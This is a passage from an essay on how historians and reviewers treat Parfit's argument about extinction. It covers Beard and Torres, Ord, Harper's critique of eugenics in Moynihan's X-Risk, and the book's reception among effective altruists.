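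Beard and Torres treat everything before 2002 as the field's "prehistory", in which the main characters are novelists and worried scientists. The field itself begins with Bostrom's 2002 paper, which brought many different threats under one concept. They divide what followed into three overlapping waves:

- The first combined total utilitarianism with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits.
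- The second grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good, and adopted longtermism.
- The third studies how the systems that people depend on could fail together, and many of its members do not accept that one should maximise future value.

Beard and Torres trace the ethics of the first wave from Sidgwick to Sagan's 500 trillion people and then to Bostrom's far larger numbers. They mention Parfit's argument only in an endnote, among earlier ideas that "deserve credit". They slightly misstate it by comparing the last 1% of deaths with the difference between 1% and 99%, while Parfit starts from peace. But they also state the condition that Parfit left unspoken, that civilization might rebuild after the smaller war. Beard and Torres point out that Parfit considered only extinction, whereas Bostrom also considered permanent failures that leave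 people alive.

Beard and Torres mention Parfit once in their section on longtermism, and they leave out the two wars, which one might expect to find there. They say that he and Peter Singer inspired the philosopher Toby Ord to give away much of his income. To explain why extinction would be bad, they quote a 2013 article by Beckstead, Singer and Matt Wage, who write that billions of painful deaths would be "by far, not the worst thing" about it. The worst thing would be that there were no future generations. This is close to Parfit's ranking without his example, and elsewhere Torres connects Beckstead to Parfit directly. The chapter therefore makes Parfit's influence on the second wave look smaller than it probably was.

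Third-wave writers draw less on Parfit. Beard and Torres, who count themselves as part of this wave, take the work of Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher, as one starting point. She argues that a catastrophe is bad because of the harm to "living, breathing human beings", so she doesn't think extinction is much worse than a slightly smaller disaster. In Torres's terms, this is an equivalence view applied to research priorities.

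### Ord and the *New York Review*

Ord gives Parfit a more personal role. He studied under Parfit at Oxford and calls him his "mentor", according to a February 2021 essay in The New York Review of Books on Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). When he was younger, Ord sometimes took comfort in the idea that the end of humanity might not be bad, because people who never exist cannot suffer. In Torres's terms, he was drawn to an equivalence view and later moved to a further-loss view.

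The reasons that changed Ord's mind include both of Parfit's appeals, to happiness and to ideal goods. But these make up only one of the five arguments in *The Precipice*. Ord also appeals to the harm to people now alive, a debt to the past generations who built civilization, virtues that humanity as a whole should have, and the chance that humans are the only rational beings in the universe. A reader who rejects Parfit's view of future people could still accept some of the other arguments.

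The essay puts Parfit at the start of a philosophical tradition, as the first of the professional philosophers who "soon" took up Schell and Sagan's point about unborn generations. Schell wrote in 1982, Sagan in 1983 and Parfit in 1984, which makes this account look convincing.

Philosophers had started earlier. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, considers the argument that extinction matters because so many flourishing lives could otherwise follow, and he cites 1978 papers by Kavka and Sikora before he cites Parfit. Mantella mentions another philosopher, Bennett, who suggested in the same year that people might be obliged not to leave humanity's important business unfinished. So versions of both of Parfit's appeals were in print four years before Schell's book.

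The essay also shows how much Ord adds by combining the value of the future with probabilities. Suppose that each century of civilization is worth V and that humanity has a one in six chance of ending in each century. The expected value of the future is then 6V. Halving the risk adds 6V and halving it again adds 12V, so each halving is worth twice as much as the one before. The essay calls this result perverse, because the more people sacrifice for the future, the more they ought to sacrifice. The objection applies to a duty to maximise expected value, which is not part of Parfit's comparison of three outcomes.

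### Popularizer, antecedent or founder

These descriptions of Parfit conflict less than they seem to. The *New York Review* credits him with founding population ethics, a field that covers much more than extinction. He could have founded that field and still have been a late, though unusually clear, writer on extinction, as Moynihan sees him. Torres's word "popularized" is consistent with this, and in Torres's classification Parfit matters mostly because his example shows where two views differ. He gets the least credit in the history of a research field, where Bostrom's definition matters more than an argument about value. A historian of the same field could also start from a different tradition. Hecker, in a Cambridge dissertation, interprets existential risk research through Martin Heidegger, Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders, who wrote about technology and human agency after the Second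 World War.

The histories differ over which of Parfit's two appeals they emphasize. The *New York Review* attributes to him the claim that killing the last 1% would vastly reduce "the sum of possible human happiness", which is the reason he assigned to classical utilitarians. Moynihan's *TANK* essay emphasizes the appeal to achievement. Torres's article on health care refers to lost future people and value, and connects Parfit with the longtermists Torres opposes.

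## How Moynihan's account has been received

Few writers on *X-Risk* discuss Parfit, and neither of the two fullest reviews names him. One accuses Moynihan of leaving eugenics out of the history. The other asks whether Moynihan's Kantian reason for preventing extinction is good enough. Both criticisms have implications for Parfit's argument, but these have to be inferred because the reviewers do not draw them.

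### Eugenics between the wars

In *Elites Against Extinction*, a 2021 review for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Tyler Harper objected that the word "eugenics" never appears in *X-Risk*. Eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Harper, who taught environmental studies at Bates College, thinks Moynihan left the word out on purpose because several of the writers Moynihan admires for thinking about humanity's long future were eugenicists.

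Harper's main example is the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. In *Daedalus* (1923), Haldane imagined a future in which embryos grow outside the womb. Without this technique, he wrote, civilization would have collapsed, because the "less desirable members of the population" were having more children. According to Harper, Moynihan describes Haldane's eugenics as the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution" and presents the artificial womb as anticipating the feminist Shulamith Firestone, without mentioning that Haldane wanted it for eugenic purposes.

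Harper adds many other interwar writers. In 1926 the geneticist Ronald Fisher asked whether eugenics could stop civilizations from decaying. Two years later the doctor Charles Bond compared the "biologically feeble" poor to cancer cells and said higher fertility among elites might decide "race survival". The biologist Julian Huxley warned in 1936 that unless people widely adopted eugenics, "Humanity will gradually destroy itself." Huxley was a leading figure in the movement for decades. He presided over the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics*. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Eugenics and the Modern Synthesis, Part II* describes him as personifying the link between eugenics and modern evolutionary theory.

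Much of this evidence, though, is about decline rather than extinction. Fisher feared that civilization would decay, and Bond that the poor would outbreed the rich. Moynihan had told 80,000 Hours a few months before Harper's review that Victorians worried far more about humanity degenerating than about its disappearing. This would be a fair reason to leave most of Harper's eugenicists out of a book about extinction alone. But Moynihan chose *X-Risk* as his title, and existential risk also includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential, which many eugenicists feared. Some of them also had extinction in mind. The novelist Olaf Stapledon, whom Moynihan admires, said in a 1931 broadcast called "The Remaking of Man" that a catastrophe might "disinfect the earth of the microbe, man".

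Harper also complains that Moynihan shares the optimism of the technology billionaires he criticises. In *The Guardian*, Moynihan had mocked Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos for neglecting crises on Earth in favour of space. Yet he writes in the book that "the path of bioenhancement" leads to "maturity over extinction", and that maturity may require people to leave the Earth. Harper takes this as a wish to rehabilitate eugenics, but the quotations don't go that far. Someone can support genetic treatments that people choose for themselves and still oppose letting any authority decide who may have children. But Moynihan needed to draw that distinction, and he would have had to if he had included eugenics in his history.

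Harper concedes that the wish to prevent extinction is laudable, and says he found Moynihan thoughtful and modest when they once spoke on a panel together. He points out that Haldane opposed imperialism and that Huxley spoke out against the Nazi programme. He also thinks Torres was "rather hyperbolic" in writing that Bostrom's philosophy contained all the ingredients of a genocidal catastrophe. Truthdig's *A Short History of Eugenics* has since made a broader accusation than Harper's, describing longtermism itself as an example of the "eternal return of eugenics".

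Moynihan does not appear to have published a reply to Harper. In the 80,000 Hours interview he had called Haldane the "godfather of longtermism in a sense" and faulted him only for bad forecasts, such as Haldane's guess that people would need eight million years to reach the Moon. Longtermists have answered the general charge. *noticing the skulls longtermism edition*, a post by one of them on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that efforts to prevent extinction have racist and eugenic precedents, but calls it "farcical" to equate transhumanism with eugenics and says the critics ignore what longtermists actually do.

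### Whether the charge reaches Parfit

Harper's evidence concerns writers who wanted to remake humanity. Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal were among the first to grasp how long the future could be and how much good it could contain. Parfit draws on Sidgwick instead in his 1984 passage, and Harper doesn't discuss Sidgwick or Bernal. Harper's review therefore gives no reason to think that eugenics shaped Parfit's argument about the two wars.

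The argument also lacks the eugenicists' central idea that some people's survival matters more than others'. Bond would have cared a great deal about who survived, but Parfit does not say who the surviving 1% are, and his comparison does not depend on it.

Parfit's appeal to achievement is easier to misuse. Someone who values the future for its best science and art might conclude that gifted people should have more children and others fewer. The philosopher Anthony Ludovici wrote in the 1920s that "eugenic mating" would decide "the survival of human life in a desirable form". Parfit does not say that selective breeding produces achievement or that it is acceptable to control who has children, and one would have to add both claims to get from his view to Ludovici's.

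A critic who wanted to extend Harper's charge to Parfit would do better to start with Parfit's last restatement. Hear This Idea quotes it from the third volume of *On What Matters*, where Parfit expects that "future humans, or supra-humans" may achieve great goods. Haldane had imagined something similar in 1927, with humanity evolving into other forms and spreading through the galaxy. But the resemblance does not show that Parfit took the idea from Haldane, and Parfit does not propose any way of producing supra-humans.

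### Kantian respect and people who may never exist

The other full review appeared in 2022 in a journal on justice between generations. The reviewer welcomes Moynihan's use of Kant as an important contribution, because most philosophers who write about extinction judge it by its consequences. But the reviewer doubts that explaining why rational beings care about their survival is enough to justify their efforts to secure it. Humanity might, for example, be able to survive only by wiping out all non-rational life, or only if some rational people agreed to destroy themselves. A theory that gives unconditional value to reason alone might permit the first, and it is unclear what it would imply about the second.

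An explanation of a concern can be correct even if the concern is misplaced. Evolution may explain why parents favour their own children without settling how far they should. Moynihan goes further, since he thinks a rational being cannot consistently be indifferent to the end of reason. Even if he is right, it follows only that everyone has some reason to prevent extinction, not that this reason outweighs the lives of animals or of the people sacrificed.

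The reviewer also asks whether Kant's demand that people respect each other's autonomy covers people who may never exist. Killing the last 1% of humanity would clearly violate that demand, but if everyone freely decided not to have children, this would violate nobody's autonomy. A Kantian who thinks respect is owed only to actual people therefore has no objection to voluntary extinction, and can object to the 100% war only because it has more victims. A Kantian who includes possible people must instead accept that every couple who decides against another child fails to respect someone, even though no one could identify that person.

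Parfit's population ethics starts from this difficulty. Because of the Non-Identity Problem, there is no fixed group of future people to whom we could owe respect in advance, so he compares whole outcomes. The reviewer does not mention this work, but anyone trying to answer the question would soon need it.

By the time the review appeared, Moynihan had already moved away from Kant. He told 80,000 Hours that he had been reading more Sidgwick and now found an impartial view of value "far more coherent". He said the book had placed "too much unique significance on humanity" and made it sound as if people create value rather than discover it. Kant had argued that harming animals is wrong only because it might degrade humans, which Moynihan called "kind of a ridiculous view". He now thought that if humans disappeared, animals' lives would still have value, but no one would be trying to increase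 it.

This largely answers the reviewer's example about wiping out non-rational life. It also brings Moynihan closer to the view of Parfit's classical utilitarians than one would guess from the last chapter of *X-Risk*.

### The welcome from effective altruists

Effective altruists gave the book its warmest reception. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Moynihan for 80,000 Hours, called it amazing. He was sceptical at first, partly because the thesis was convenient for him. Strange beliefs about the universe would explain why past generations did not share his worry about extinction. The number of quotations in the book convinced him.

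Hear This Idea used Moynihan's history to answer two complaints about spending money on existential risk. Some critics say the concern reads like bad science fiction, and Hear This Idea replied that it has a long and varied history and is no "transitory fad". Others say the concern is ancient wisdom repackaged to attract funding, and Hear This Idea replied that the specific idea of existential risk is new.

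Moynihan's history is a better answer to the second complaint, because it can show that people worried about extinction long before Silicon Valley donors did. It can't show more than that. By his own account, the principle of plenitude misled people for about two thousand years, so a belief's long history is no sign that it is true.

Hear This Idea quotes Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* after Sidgwick, Öpik, Heilbroner and Sagan, followed by the later passage from *On What Matters*. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Moynihan mentions Parfit only in passing. He credits the impartial concern for later generations to Sidgwick and the economist Francis Edgeworth, who in the 1870s compared the generations to a series of waves. Edgeworth asked how much each generation should pass on to the next to maximize the total joy across all of them.

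A blogger's *Book Review* (2021) is less favorable. It gives *X-Risk* three stars and describes it as "a kind of sermon" urging people to take existential risk more seriously. The reviewer, who believes in God and claims no competence to judge the historical evidence, objects to the philosophy on the grounds that if values are only rules people give themselves, people who do not feel like saving the world can decline to adopt a rule that requires it.

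Another of the blogger's objections also applies to Parfit's appeal to achievement. Moynihan writes of "untold scope" for improvement in ethics, politics, the arts and the sciences. The blogger replies that ethics and politics can only get worse once people have got them right, and that people might have to alter their own minds to care about ever more art and science. Parfit could agree that there is a limit to progress in ethics, because he thinks humanity is still far from it, but that part of his case would weaken once people reached it.

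### Gaps in the record

Moynihan claims that for most of history people could not have conceived of human extinction, but almost all their thoughts are lost. When Wiblin asked why his method was reliable, Moynihan compared it with palaeontology. Most animals left no fossils, yet palaeontologists know the overall shape of the history of life. They also assume that the oldest known fossil of a species is probably not the first of its kind, and Moynihan tries to be as cautious about dating the first appearance of an idea. Wiblin later pointed out that very few works by women or slaves survive from the ancient world. Moynihan replied that most people then probably lived too close to subsistence to think about such abstract questions, and that the records that survive tend to be from the few who did.

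Moynihan also said that finding an author from 300 BC who wrote about the future of humanity with as much insight and detail as Toby Ord would prove him wrong. This was his equivalent of the "Precambrian rabbit", a fossil mammal in rocks far too old to contain one, which Haldane supposedly said would shake his confidence in evolution.

He admitted that this test sets the goalposts "very wide", and it is too easy for his theory to pass. An ancient author didn't need to know anything about probability or nuclear weapons to understand that humanity might vanish for good. It would be fairer to look for one who thought that humans could die out while nature carried on, and who did not expect them to return, live on other worlds or survive as souls. The comparison with fossils also favours him, because copyists chose which ancient books to preserve and may have neglected authors who disagreed with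 them.

Moynihan more readily accepts criticism of how the book treats other cultures. He thinks it is probably Eurocentric, and says the most useful criticism has come from readers who told him about other traditions. He has since learned that the Mohists, an early Chinese school, argued for impartial concern for everyone. But he thinks they also trusted heaven to make the good prevail, so he does not credit them with the modern idea.

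Some readers object that Moynihan tells a flattering story of progress. When he wrote of humanity reaching maturity, they called it megalomania to treat past generations as immature. He replied that he thinks of humanity as about eleven or twelve years old. He accepts that a history like his can become a "triumphalist narrative", and advises people to distrust the history of ideas as much as they do moral philosophy.

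Moynihan's own examples do not show steady progress. The nineteenth-century geologist Charles Lyell was so committed to a balanced, unchanging Earth that he expected iguanodons to return. Moynihan thinks this view delayed the understanding of mass extinctions by about a century, until Luis and Walter Alvarez argued in 1980 that an impact had killed the dinosaurs.

Moynihan also admitted to 80,000 Hours that the book does not separate clearly enough the idea that humanity might die out from the idea that extinction would destroy a future worth far more than the whole past. Parfit contributed only to the second idea, so a reader who confuses the two will find it hard to see what Parfit added.

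Researchers now cite the book as a standard history. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review article in a Cambridge journal, refers readers to Moynihan and Torres for detailed histories of the concept, then discusses what could kill everyone and how likely that is. The citation shows that the book is useful, but the article does not test Moynihan's claims about what people in earlier periods were able to think.

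### Whether a pedigree matters

Harper cites the eugenicists as a warning, and effective altruists cite a long line of earlier thinkers as support. Neither history can settle whether Parfit was right about the two wars. That depends partly on how long the Earth will stay habitable and whether survivors could rebuild, which have nothing to do with who first estimated the figure or with Haldane's politics.

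Origins matter more for the judgement that losing humanity's future would be terrible, because nobody can check that by measurement and people judge it partly by how the cases strike them. If someone found extinction terrible only because they had absorbed a fear that the wrong people were having children, they would have good reason to distrust their reaction. Harper has evidence that such fears influenced Bond and Huxley, but offers none about Parfit.

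The same kind of suspicion can also work in Parfit's favour. Moynihan's history suggests one possible reason most people would reject Parfit's ranking: they still half expect whatever is lost to come back, as believers in plenitude did. If so, their reaction deserves less trust. But some people, after careful thought, hold that nobody is harmed by never existing, and Parfit's defenders have to answer that argument whatever its history.

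Harper's warning is more relevant to decisions about how to prevent extinction. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined a very rich and almost entirely white group surviving a catastrophe in bunkers and rebuilding afterwards. On Parfit's ranking, this would be far better than extinction, but it would still be unjust to plan for it. People who know how the eugenicists talked about survival may be quicker to notice when a plan to save humanity excludes most people.
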